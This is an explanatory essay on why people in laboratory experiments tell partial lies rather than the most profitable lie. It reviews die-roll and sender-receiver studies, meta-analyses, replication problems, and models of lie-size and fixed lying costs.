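# Why people avoid the most profitable lie: lie-size costs, honesty image and plausibility

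## The die-roll task and the puzzle of the partial lie

Lying aversion is the reluctance to state a falsehood even when it would pay and nobody could find out. For decades economists left it out of their models and assumed that people with private information, such as a shopkeeper who knows her own income, report whatever earns them the most unless they fear punishment. Over the past two decades economists, psychologists and sociologists have tested that assumption in experiments where participants can misreport a private outcome for money. Many participants tell the truth even though lying would earn them more. Others lie but stop short of the most profitable lie, which is a separate puzzle because they have already accepted being dishonest and still earn less than they could.

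### The task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi devised the experiment that most of this research builds on and reported it in *Lies in Disguise* (2008; journal version 2013). Between 2004 and 2007 they added a short exercise to the end of other experimenters' laboratory sessions in Zurich. Each student got a six-sided die and read on a screen that the die would set a small extra payment for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 paid that many Swiss francs (a franc was worth about 80 US cents), and a 6 paid nothing. The student rolled in private, remembered the first number and typed it in. The instructions asked students to roll at least once more to check that the die worked properly. Every screen included a reminder that only the first roll counted.

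Nobody could catch a liar, because the experimenters stayed out of the room, the extra rolls meant that the number left showing on the die proved nothing, and one honest person in six really does roll a 5. This makes it an unobserved game, in which only the participant knows the true outcome, the number they actually rolled. The researchers do know the prior probability of each outcome, its likelihood before anyone rolls, which is one sixth for a fair die. If everyone were honest, each payoff would make up about 16.7 percent of the reports. A departure too large for chance means that some people lied, although the researchers can't tell which ones.

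A person who cared only about money would not even need to look at the die. Reporting a 5 carries no risk and pays the most, so a room full of such people would report nothing else. The 389 students who took the basic version for the first time did something quite different:

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if all are honest (%) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
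| Reported (%) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 |

Some of them were plainly honest, since 6.4 percent reported the roll that paid nothing. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used this figure to estimate the honest share of the group. If nobody lies to earn zero, everyone who reports a zero is honest. Honest people roll that number one time in six, so their share is six times 6.4 percent, or 39 percent. A similar calculation puts an upper limit on the share of money-maximisers. Reports of 5 exceed the honest rate by about 18 percentage points, and multiplying that by 6/5, to include the maximisers who really rolled a 5, gives at most 22 percent. Both figures are rough. Only 25 people reported a zero, so ordinary sampling error would allow an honest share anywhere from a quarter to a little over a half.

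More than a quarter of the students claimed 4 francs, though only about a sixth would be expected to roll a 4. Unless people who rolled a 5 reported a lower number, at least roughly one student in ten must have falsely claimed a 4, passing up a fifth franc that was just as easy to claim. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about 20 percent of the students neither told the truth nor claimed the maximum.

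### Two decisions, not one

A maximal lie is a false report of the outcome that pays most. A partial lie is a false report that pays more than the truth but less than the maximum. A student who rolled a 6, worth nothing, could report it honestly, tell a maximal lie by claiming 5 francs, or tell a partial lie by claiming 1 to 4 francs. A student who rolled a 4 could profit only from the maximal lie.

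Whether to lie and how much to claim are therefore separate decisions, and an explanation can be right about one but wrong about the other. Not every experiment can test both. *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, points out that a person who tossed the losing side of a coin can lie only by the maximum amount. Partial lies need at least three outcomes. They are very common in the matrix task, where participants search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten and then report their own score. Some people inflate their scores, but often few or none claim to have solved everything. However, a participant may sincerely believe in a wrong solution, which makes the results harder to interpret. Honest mistakes are much less likely with a die.

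Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran several variations to see what would reduce claims of 4. In one, a 4 paid 4.90 francs, so claiming it instead of the maximum cost only a tenth of a franc. The share claiming 4 was 29.6 percent, against 24.2 percent in a comparison group playing the usual game at the same sessions, and the two distributions did not differ significantly. One would expect a much larger share if people chose 4 because it was a cheap way to avoid the top claim. In another version, students took their winnings out of an envelope of coins, sealed the remainder in a second envelope and dropped it into a box by the door, so the experimenters could not tell who had claimed what. Some 24.1 percent still took 4 francs, compared with 28.6 percent of students whose envelopes stayed on their desks, and this difference was not significant either.

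In a version without a die, 34 students chose a payment between 0 and 5 francs, so they could take the full amount without lying. Twenty-nine took 5 francs, four took 4 and one took 1. A few people may therefore hold back because they dislike looking greedy, and this could also explain some of the 4s in the main experiment. Only five students took less than the maximum, which is too few to estimate reliably how many of the 4s it explains.

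### Ninety studies, four findings

In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies that used this kind of task, covering 429 treatments (versions of an experiment) and 44,390 people in 47 countries. They obtained the raw data for 54 studies and reconstructed the rest from published graphs and tables. They included only studies in which participants drew a random outcome that the experimenter could not see, the experimenter knew the odds, and participants were paid according to what they reported.

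Some of these studies used dice, some coins and some draws from an urn, at very different rates of pay. To compare them, Abeler and colleagues converted every report into a standardized report. Write $\pi$ for the payoff that a report earns, $E$ for the average payoff under honest reporting, and $\pi_{\min}$ and $\pi_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest payoffs on offer. Then

$$
r = \frac{\pi - E}{E - \pi_{\min}} \ \text{ if } \pi < E, \qquad r = \frac{\pi - E}{\pi_{\max} - E} \ \text{ if } \pi \geq E .
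$$

The scale runs from −1, for the lowest-paying report, to +1, for the highest-paying. A group of honest people averages 0, and a group that always claims the maximum averages 1. In the Zurich game, honest reports pay 2.50 francs on average and the maximum is 5. The 389 students claimed 3.52 francs on average, so their score is (3.52 − 2.50) / 2.50, or about 0.41.

The average across all the studies was 0.234. In an experiment that pays between nothing and one dollar, honest reporting would earn 50 cents on average and constant lying would earn a dollar, while participants actually take home 62 cents on average. People give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying, and raising the stakes changes this very little. If each person is treated as a separate observation, the data rule out an average of 0.25 or more. If the analysis allows for similarities among people in the same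 study, the data rule out only averages of 0.38 or more, which is still far below 1.

The meta-study sums up the reports in four findings:

1. The average report stays well below the maximum.
2. Whatever the odds of the draw, people report more than one outcome. With six equally likely outcomes, all six turn up in almost every treatment, including the one that pays least.
3. When all outcomes are equally likely, people report a better-paid outcome at least as often as a worse-paid one.
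4. When there are more than three outcomes, people report some outcomes below the top one more often than those outcomes occur.

A mix of people who never lie and people who always claim the maximum would explain the first three findings but not the fourth. In such a group, the average would fall between 0 and 1, and every outcome would appear, with the top one most frequent and the others tied. The group would never over-report the second-highest outcome. Real groups do so in almost every treatment with a six-sided die, and any explanation of partial lies has to account for this.

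We can't tell from the average of 0.234 how many people lied or by how much. Two very different groups playing the Zurich game could both average 0.234. In the first, 23.4 percent of people always claim 5 francs and everyone else is honest. A sixth of those claimants really did roll a 5, so about 20 percent of the group lies, by 3 francs on average. In the second, 70 percent of people add one franc to whatever they rolled, unless they already have a 5, so nearly 60 percent of the group lies, each by one franc.

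Small lies alone do not produce too many 4s either. In the group that adds a franc, people who rolled a 3 report a 4, but an equal number who rolled a 4 report a 5, so the share of 4s stays at one sixth. For that share to rise, more people must move up to 4 than move from 4 to 5. Some people must be willing to turn a 1 or a 2 into a 4, while others (or the same people after a better roll) will not turn a 4 into a 5.

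Rerolling could also produce the excess of 4- and 5-franc reports. Someone who rolls twice and reports the better result will claim 4 francs 25 percent of the time and 5 francs 31 percent of the time, which is close to the Zurich results. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked for extra rolls partly to make lying easier, because they thought people would find it easier to report a number they had seen than to invent one. Abeler and colleagues found that reports are higher in experiments where the researchers suggest extra rolls. Only about one experiment in five did so, though, while the excess of second-highest reports is nearly universal. Participants can also reroll without being prompted, so rerolling may well contribute to the excess. But reporting a later, better roll that falls short of the maximum is still a partial lie, and rerolling doesn't explain why someone who has decided to ignore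 the rules would feel bound by the second roll.

Practice does not remove partial lies. When 111 of the Zurich participants returned for a later session, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 to 77 percent. More than half now claimed the maximum, but a quarter still claimed 4. The meta-study found a weaker effect of experience. In experiments that ask for many reports in a row, people start with lower claims than in one-shot experiments and raise them only slowly. When participants reported a long series of two-outcome draws, such as coin tosses, only 3.6 percent claimed the winning side every time.

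### How far to trust the evidence

According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper on dishonesty by Dan Ariely, Francesca Gino and others over concerns that its data were fabricated. A 2008 paper of Ariely's on dishonesty, in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, drew an expression of concern in 2024 because of doubts about whether its results replicate. This matters a little for the die-roll literature because Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite the 2008 paper, which introduced the matrix task, in support of their reading.

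The wider problem is selective publication. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 articles. He estimated that exact repetitions of the significant tests would succeed only 38 percent of the time. Of the published tests, 69 percent were significant, but he estimated that 8 percent of all tests run, published or not, would have been. Gerlach and colleagues, who had collected those articles, had already found signs of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty.

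Averages across studies also depend on how often each paper is counted. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticized Gerlach and colleagues' estimates of the share of liars in coin and die tasks. Gerlach and colleagues had counted one paper, which tempted people in 16 countries with a chocolate, 48 times, once for each condition. Counting it once would raise the average share of liars in coin tasks from 30 to 35 percent. Joe, Leif and Uri also objected that the estimated share of liars in die tasks depends on the few people who report the lowest outcome. The same is true of the Zurich estimate of 39 percent honest. Gerlach and colleagues accepted several corrections and replied that their main measure was the standardized report, which does not require estimating the share of liars.

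The four findings are less vulnerable to error than most of this literature. Bartoš tested claims that some circumstance makes people more or less dishonest, and such claims depend on small differences between groups. The meta-study's findings mostly compare reports with the known odds of a die or a coin. No single study contributes more than 8 percent of the participants, so one bad dataset could not create the pattern. The figure of 0.234 is the weakest of the four findings because it reflects which people and rewards researchers chose, and country averages range from about 0.1 to 0.5. The excess of second-highest reports does not depend on any such average, because it appears within many individual treatments.

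### Four explanations

People may face a lie-size cost, an internal cost that grows with the distance between the report and the truth. They would then stop raising their report when the next franc is no longer worth the extra discomfort. They may instead face a fixed lying cost, which is the same for every lie, so they only have to decide whether to lie at all. An image concern is a wish to be thought honest for its own sake, and it would make people avoid whichever claim looks most like a liar's. A plausibility concern is a wish to be believed because disbelief has consequences, such as a check, a refusal or a fine.

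Either of the last two motives favours a 4 only if a 4 looks more honest than a 5. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi checked this by showing the instructions to 60 other students and paying them to guess what participants had reported. The 41 who had never played expected 28 percent of claims to be 5s and only 17 percent to be 4s, almost exactly the honest rate, so a 4 looked honest to them. The 19 who had played before were more suspicious, expecting 48 percent 5s and 23 percent 4s. Participants in the Zurich game faced no penalty if they were disbelieved, which seems to favour image over plausibility as the motive, but Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi concede that some may still have worried about detection.

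## The view that a bigger lie costs more

A lie-size cost would explain why a student who rolls a 2 might claim 4 francs instead of 5. Many people say they are reluctant to tell big lies. Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, gave students in Stockholm a questionnaire about deception, and 88 percent agreed that they were less inclined to lie the bigger the lie had to be for others to believe them. Nearly 80 percent rejected the statement that there are no degrees of lying. But people can give such answers without giving up any money, so the case for a lie-size cost has to rest on working out what behavior it would produce and on experiments with money at stake.

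### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied a sender who knows a number, such as the quality of a stock, and a receiver who must act on the sender's claim about it. The sender wants the receiver to think the number is higher than it is. Most earlier theorists had assumed either that such a sender can say anything at no cost or that she can withhold information but never lie. Kartik assumed that she can lie, but at a cost. In the basic case, the cost is lowest when she tells the truth, and each further step away from the truth adds more to the cost than the step before, as when the cost rises with the square of the distance. He multiplies this cost by a number, $k$, that represents how strongly the sender minds lying.

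In a simplified example, suppose the true number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The sender gains 1 euro for each point she adds to the receiver's estimate, and lying causes her discomfort equivalent to 0.25 euros times the square of the distance between her claim and the true number. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing course alone, a sender whose number is 50 claims about 52. The receiver expects this, takes off 2 points and estimates 50. The lie does not mislead the receiver, but the sender still bears discomfort equivalent to 1 euro. If she reported 50 truthfully, she would avoid that discomfort, but the receiver would still take off 2 points and estimate 48, which would lose her 2 euros.

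A sender whose number is 99 cannot add 2 points without passing the maximum of 100. In this example everyone above about 97 claims 100, and the receiver takes a claim of 100 to mean about 98. Kartik proves that some senders bunch at the top however much people mind lying. Claims stay close to the truth when people mind a great deal, but if they hardly mind at all, most claims are at the top and the receiver learns little from them.

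Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to recommend a company's shares too warmly when their own firm is also helping that company to sell them. His model also has some laboratory support, as it best fitted the results of an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011). Senders in the experiment could communicate through free messages, by visibly throwing money away, or both. They preferred the free messages, and those with high numbers began to throw money away only when their interests and the receiver's moved further apart.

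Even if a model with lying costs fits the data well, the fit doesn't show where those costs come from. Kartik lists three sources: audits that lead to penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, and a plain aversion to lying. He also shows that a chance of meeting a gullible receiver can have the same mathematical effect as a lying cost. He calls the assumption that costs accelerate as lies get bigger "substantive but natural", and gives the example of an audit with a fixed chance of detection and penalties that rise faster than the size of the lie. Nobody can audit a private die roll, so there the acceleration would have to come from the aversion to lying itself.

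### Why the cost has to accelerate

The die-roll task is simpler than Kartik's setting because no receiver discounts the claim. Each extra point pays a fixed amount, say 1 euro, so a person only has to compare that euro with the extra discomfort. The table gives the net gain in euros (money minus discomfort) from lies of different sizes, under four assumptions about discomfort.

| Cost of lying (euros) | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
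|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × distance squared | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −1.25 |
| 0.8 per point | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 per point | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 × square root of distance | −0.50 | −0.12 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Under the squared cost, the first point of exaggeration costs 0.25 euros, the second 0.75 and the third 1.25, so the person stops after two. With a steady cost of 0.8 euros per point, she tells the maximal lie, because if the first point is worth taking then so is every later one. At 1.2 euros per point, she doesn't lie at all. Under the square-root cost, which rises more slowly as the lie grows, small lies aren't worth telling but large ones are.

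The general condition is short. Write $C(d)$ for the cost of a lie of $d$ points. A person stops at $d$, with room to go higher, only if the last point was worth adding and the next one is not:

$$
C(d) - C(d-1) \;\leq\; 1 \;\leq\; C(d+1) - C(d).
$$

So for someone to stop at a partial lie, the next point must cost more than the last one did, apart from ties. It is not enough that bigger lies cost more in total, since that is true of all four costs in the table. Assuming that people differ in how much they mind lying does not help either. If each person has the same cost for every point, above 1 euro for some people and below it for others, the group splits into people who never lie and people who always claim the maximum, and that mixture cannot produce too many second-highest reports.

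Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, assume instead that two small lies cost at least as much as one large lie covering the same distance. The squared cost violates this assumption, because two one-point lies cost 0.50 euros together while a single two-point lie costs 1 euro. The assumption has some appeal, since someone who lies twice has been dishonest twice. Suppose someone would turn a true 4 into a 5 because the extra euro outweighs the cost of that one-point lie. If her true number is 2, the assumption implies that reporting 5 instead of 4 adds no more discomfort than that one-point lie would, so she never stops at 4. Only someone who would report a true 4 honestly could report a 2 as a 4. Gneezy and his co-authors therefore explain partial lies mostly by people's wish to seem honest.

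We need data to tell which assumption is right, and introspection helps little. People may well feel that a huge lie is worse than a small one without having any view on whether the fifth point of exaggeration bothers them more than the fourth.

### What the reports of such liars should look like

A person with the squared cost reports 2 points more than her roll is worth, up to the maximum. A roll worth 0 becomes a 2, and a roll worth 1 becomes a 3. The view's most distinctive prediction is that reports track true outcomes in this way. If liars instead make the same claim whatever they rolled, distance from the truth is not what limits them. Researchers can check the prediction directly only if they know each true outcome, as in the observed games that economists ran later.

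The prediction has consequences for unobserved games as well, and they are awkward for the simplest form of the view:

| True outcome (euros) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report under the squared cost | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Report if every lie also costs a flat 0.80 euros | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In the first row of reports, people report a 4 only when the true outcome is 2. People who add a single franc report a 4 only when it is 3. Each person reports 4 for at most one true outcome as long as the cost of a lie depends only on its size, each added point, from the first onward, raises that cost by more than the one before, and every point pays the same amount. Any mix of these people, with or without honest people, would therefore report 4 at most one time in six (16.7 percent), far below the 27.2 percent in Zurich.

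Adding a flat charge for any lie fixes this. With 0.80 euros on top of the squared cost, only a lie of 2 points is worth telling, so a person who rolled a 4 stays honest. People who rolled a 2 also claim 4. A group with 39 percent honest people and 61 percent people who face these costs would claim 4 about 27 percent of the time and report zero about 6.5 percent of the time, both close to the Zurich figures. It would claim 5 only 27 percent of the time, against 35 percent in Zurich. The example shows little more than that the pattern is possible, because it works only if the flat charge is between 0.75 and 1 euro.

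The view could be adjusted in other ways. The discomfort of lying might depend on the true number, so that turning a 1 into a 3 feels worse than turning a 3 into a 5. People might also care less about each additional franc, although a student's fifth franc probably doesn't matter much less to her than her fourth. Each adjustment makes the view more flexible and harder to refute with reports from a game where researchers can't see the true numbers.

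### Cheating up to the limit of one's self-respect

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) gave a psychological reason for discomfort to accelerate as a lie grows. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, which introduced the matrix task, they proposed that people want the money but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Someone who solved four grids can treat a claim of five as harmless rounding up, but not a claim of fifteen. Under this theory, known as self-concept maintenance, cheating causes almost no discomfort up to some limit and a great deal beyond it, which is an extreme form of acceleration. Because the discomfort comes from how people see themselves, the theory predicts that they would hold back even if no one else ever saw the claim.

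A limit of this kind would also explain why the size of the payment matters so little. Under the squared cost, a person who exaggerates by 2 points at 1 euro per point should exaggerate by 4 points at 2 euros per point, because each point now justifies twice the discomfort. But Abeler and colleagues found in their meta-study that higher stakes barely change what people report. This fits much better with a person who allows herself two extra points, whatever a point is worth.

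The best-known evidence for the theory came from a memory exercise. Before working on the grids, participants tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, the commandments group reported solving 1.45 fewer grids than the books group, about half a standard deviation. Mazar and her co-authors argued that the commandments had drawn people's attention to their own moral standards and so reduced how much they could comfortably cheat. In other experiments in the same paper, people cheated less after signing an honour code and more when they earned tokens that they exchanged for cash moments later.

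Verschuere and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, combined 25 direct repetitions of the commandments experiment, which followed a protocol fixed in advance and included 5,786 participants. Their main analysis used 19 of these repetitions, with 4,674 people. Participants who could cheat reported 0.11 more grids after the commandments than after the books, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even an effect a tenth the size of the original falls outside that range.

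To explain the gap, the replicators noted that the new experiments tested people in smaller groups and that participants may have known more about dishonesty research than students did ten years earlier (Medical Xpress, 2018). Either difference could matter, but it seems unlikely that either would have eliminated the whole effect in so many places. Verschuere called the theory "very appealing" and asked for more replications of the evidence behind it. Few seem to have followed. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry for the paper, *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, that lists only this attempt and classes it as failed.

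After the failed repetitions, researchers no longer have good reason to think that recalling the commandments reduces cheating, but the repetitions did not test whether people limit how much they cheat. Modest exaggeration appears in many matrix experiments with no moral reminder, even if honest mistakes account for some of it. The theory has lost the evidence that set it apart from other explanations. Many of those also allow people to cheat a little, and the memory exercise was supposed to show that people's view of themselves decides how much. The honour-code and token experiments address the same question, but the atlas lists no repetition of either, and they come from a paper that now carries an expression of concern.

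### Three ways to measure a lie

The size of a lie has so far meant the number of points between the report and the truth. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel point out that it could mean three different things, which experiments often run together:

- **Money gained.** A lie that earns 5 euros is bigger than one that earns 1 euro.
- **Distance from the truth.** Turning a 1 into a 9 is bigger than turning an 8 into a 9, even if both lies earn the same amount.
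- **Improbability of the claim.** Claiming an outcome that had one chance in a hundred is bigger than claiming one that had an even chance. (An unlikely claim also invites suspicion, which is a separate reason to avoid it.)

In the Zurich game, the distance between the true and reported numbers could differ from the money gained when a student rolled a 6, which paid nothing. That student could claim a 5, only one face away, and gain 5 francs. A student who rolled a 1 had to move four faces to make the same claim and gained only 4 francs. Improbability plays no part, because every face of a fair die is equally likely.

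The version in which a 4 paid 4.90 francs gives some evidence on whether people measure a lie in points or in money. Suppose a student rolled a 3 and has the squared cost, now in francs. If she measures the lie in points, claiming the 4 leaves her 1.65 francs better off after discomfort and claiming the 5 only 1.00, so she should switch to the 4. If she measures it by the money gained, the two lies are almost the same size, and either leaves her about 1 franc better off. Claims of 4 did not rise significantly in that version, which fits the money measure better, though the comparison was too rough to settle much.

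The evidence on stakes is harder to reconcile with the money measure. If discomfort grew with the square of the money gained, a person would exaggerate by the same number of euros whatever the payment per point, so doubling that payment would halve the number of points they added. The meta-study found no such drop. A defender of lie-size costs could answer that people judge a gain relative to what is on offer, so their discomfort rises with the stakes. That would fit the evidence, but a lie of a given size would then no longer cause a fixed amount of discomfort.

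### Misstating a test score

The experiment by Lundquist and colleagues kept the money constant and varied how far a lie was from the truth. In early 2005 they gave 278 students a ten-minute test of 55 questions and turned each student's rank into a score between 1 and 100. A student acting as seller then met an anonymous buyer through a computer. If both accepted a contract, the seller earned 50 kronor, about 7 dollars at the time, and the buyer ended up with 100 kronor if the seller's score was above 70 and nothing otherwise. A buyer who refused kept 50 kronor. Only 30 percent of sellers scored above 70, so a buyer with no other information did better to refuse.

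Before the decision, most sellers could send the buyer a message. Some could complete the sentence "My score is X", some a version that began with a solemn promise, and others could write what they liked. They could also send nothing. For comparison, one group of 40 students played without messages. The experimenters recorded both the score and the message but could not link either to a named student. Students then swapped roles and played once more with a new partner.

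Sellers who scored 70 or below gained roughly 13 kronor on average by lying, because buyers accepted 39 percent of sellers who claimed more than 70 and 13 percent of those who stayed silent. A seller who had scored 65 needed a lie of 6 points to claim more than 70, while one who had scored 10 needed a lie of 61. The seller's reward and the buyer's loss were the same in both cases.

Of the 167 sellers with a reason to lie, 101 did so. The form of the message made a large difference:

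| Type of message | Low scorers who lied | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "My score is X" | 43 of 56 | 77 |
| The same with a solemn promise | 36 of 56 | 64 |
| The seller's own words | 22 of 55 | 40 |

The difference in lying between sellers who sent the plain sentence and those who sent the promise could easily be chance. Sellers who wrote their own messages lied less often, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. Lundquist and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to lie in their own words, or may take a ready-made message as an invitation to lie.

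Distance mattered too, though less clearly. Each additional point on the test made a low scorer about 0.4 percentage points more likely to lie, so a seller with a score of 60 was around 20 points more likely to lie than one with a score of 10. If the score made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear about 4 percent of the time. Controlling for gender, university and whether students sold in the first or second round shrank the effect a little and raised that figure to 9 percent. The score had no detectable influence among students at the Stockholm School of Economics, who lied more, and the overall result came from students at the other two universities.

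The scores also came from a test, and people who do badly on a test may differ from people who do well. If low scorers were more honest for some unrelated reason, the results would look the same. Lundquist and colleagues concede this, but they chose a test over a random draw because they wanted students to feel they had earned their scores.

Many of the liars claimed a score no more than 15 points above the cut-off. A seller who minds bigger lies might do this because a claim of 75 is already high enough to pass. She might equally have worried that a buyer would not believe a claim of 98. Buyers were slightly more willing to accept higher claims, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

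This is reasonable evidence that people are more reluctant to tell a lie when it has to be a big one. It is much weaker evidence about partial lies in a die-roll task. A cost that rose by the same amount with each point of exaggeration would deter the seller with a score of 10 more than the seller with a score of 65, and so would a cost that rose by less with each point. To find out whether the cost accelerates, an experimenter needs a game in which every extra point of exaggeration pays more, and she needs to know each liar's true score.

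## The view that every lie costs the same

A student who rolls a 2 and claims 4 francs has broken the rule of the game just as much as one who claims 5. If she is bothered by having lied, claiming the fifth franc should not bother her more. This is the argument for a fixed lying cost, and it is consistent with the students in Stockholm saying they were reluctant to tell big lies. Outside the laboratory, big lies often do more harm and are easier to catch, so people may dislike those consequences and not the size of the lie itself.

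The idea has roots in ethical theories that treat honesty as a rule. Augustine, who wrote treatises on lying in about 395 and 420, held that every lie is a sin, even one that saves a life. Kant argued in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Neither position quite implies that all lies are equally bad. Augustine sorted lies into eight kinds, some much worse than others, but ranked them by purpose and harm, not by distance from the truth. A rule that simply forbids lying gives someone who breaks it no reason to claim 4 francs instead of 5.

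### A personal threshold

In the economic version, each person has a threshold, $t$, the amount of money that would just make up for having lied. If $x$ is the true outcome in euros and $r$ is the report, a person values each possible report at

$$
u(r) = r \ \text{ if } r = x, \qquad u(r) = r - t \ \text{ if } r \neq x .
$$

Suppose a person draws a number $x$ from 1 to 10 and earns 1 euro for each point she reports. Every false report costs her the equivalent of $t$ euros, so if she lies, her best lie is always 10. She tells it only if the gain, $10 - x$, exceeds $t$.

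Suppose someone's threshold is 4 euros. If she draws a 3, claiming 10 gains her 7 euros and leaves her 3 euros better off after subtracting her discomfort. Claiming 9 would leave her only 2 euros better off, because her discomfort would be the same. If she draws an 8, the most she could gain is 2 euros, so she tells the truth. She lies after any draw from 1 to 5. If she draws a 6, lying and honesty are equally good, and we can assume she is honest.

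If every lie costs the same, people should lie less often as their true outcome rises, because they have less to gain, and anyone who lies should report the maximum. Under the squared cost from the previous section, by contrast, someone one point short of the top still lies, while someone far below it exaggerates only part of the way.

People with different thresholds can produce a middling average without a single partial lie. Imagine a large group in which 10 percent of people have a threshold of 1.50 euros, 10 percent have 4 euros, 10 percent have 6.50 euros and the remaining 70 percent have thresholds above 9 euros, so they never lie in this game. If all ten numbers are equally likely, the group reports as follows:

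| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who lie after drawing it (%) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all reports (%) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 26 |

The average report is 6.53, which gives a standardized report of 0.23, almost exactly the average in the meta-study. Only 16 percent of the group lies, and every liar claims 10.

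A group of people with different thresholds for lying reports the lowest numbers least often, unlike a mix of people who never lie and people who always claim the maximum. In the Zurich data, reports also become more frequent as the amount rises from 0 to 3 francs. This fits the idea that people lie less when they have less to gain, although partial lies claiming 2 or 3 francs could have produced the same pattern.

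### A lie that harms nobody

The threshold is a cost of lying only if people dislike the lie itself, rather than something that usually comes with it, such as hurting or disappointing someone. In *Why do people tell the truth?*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012) designed a game to remove those other motives. They paired 258 students in Madrid as senders and receivers. Each sender saw a green or blue circle and told the receiver which colour had appeared. Whatever the true colour, the sender was paid 15 euros for announcing green and 14 for announcing blue. The receiver always got 10 euros and knew it, so a lie could not harm the receiver or disappoint any hope of money.

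All the students chose what they would say after each colour before a random draw decided who would be the sender. The blue circle had a 75 percent chance of appearing in some sessions and a 25 percent chance in the others.

| Plan | Blue likely (%) | Blue unlikely (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always announce green | 47.0 | 54.8 | 50.8 |
| Tell the truth | 39.4 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| Always announce blue | 11.4 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
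| Announce the wrong colour each time | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

More than a third of the students planned to be honest even though it would cost them a euro if the circle was blue. López-Pérez and Spiegelman call the motive for this honesty pure lie aversion and suggest that it comes from social norms and ethical principles that forbid lying, such as those of Christianity and Islam. They also considered whether senders might instead want to be as honest as the receiver expects. If blue is likely, a receiver has more reason to suspect an announcement of green, so a sender with this motive should find it easier to lie. The share of honest plans was nearly the same in both versions, which counts against that explanation.

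Students' expectations of one another did correlate with their own behavior. Those who planned to tell the truth thought that 54 percent of participants would lie about a blue circle, while those who always announced green thought 84 percent would. Perhaps people mind lying less when they think everyone does it. If so, a person's threshold could change with her surroundings. But people also tend to assume that others are like themselves, and the students gave their estimates only after making their own choices, so the correlation doesn't establish whether their expectations influenced their choices or the reverse.

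The students who always announced blue are hard to explain by a cost of lying alone, because after a green circle they were prepared to tell a lie that lost them a euro. These few seem to have cared more about looking honest than about being honest. Several explained their choice by the odds of the circle's colour or by what the receiver would think, and one wrote that the receiver would probably consider him sincere because blue was more likely. Students also chose this plan more often when blue was likely, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

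The experiment is good evidence that many people will pay to avoid a harmless lie, but it covers only thresholds of about a euro. López-Pérez and Spiegelman ask whether honesty would collapse if it cost 5 euros. The computer also recorded every plan, so some students may have wanted to look honest to the experimenters. Nobody could tell a partial lie, because there were only two possible messages.

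### Two kinds of people, or many

If every lie causes the same discomfort, that discomfort should not depend on the lie's consequences. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) seemed to show that it does depend on them. A sender knew how two options would divide some money between her and a receiver, who knew nothing about the payments. She told him, truthfully or not, that one option would earn him more, and he then chose between them. Senders lied more often when they had more to gain and less often when the receiver had more to lose.

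Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I lie to you?*, offered a simpler reading. Some people never lie, and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie would bring. When a lie would cost the receiver 10 dollars instead of 1, fewer people want that outcome in the first place, so fewer lie, even if nobody's feelings about lying have changed. Gneezy had measured how many people wanted each outcome by letting another group choose between the same payments directly, without sending a message. If half of all people never lie, the share of liars should be half the share who chose selfishly:

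| Sender's gain and receiver's loss | Chose the selfish option directly (%) | Predicted to lie (%) | Lied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar and 1 dollar | 66 | 33 | 36 |
| 1 dollar and 10 dollars | 42 | 21 | 17 |
| 10 dollars and 10 dollars | 90 | 45 | 52 |

With 75 senders in each version, chance could easily explain the gaps between the last two columns. The data therefore give no reason to think that the discomfort of lying depends on how much the liar gains or the victim loses, though they do not rule it out. Honest messages are also hard to interpret in this game, because a sender who expects not to be believed can tell the truth to mislead.

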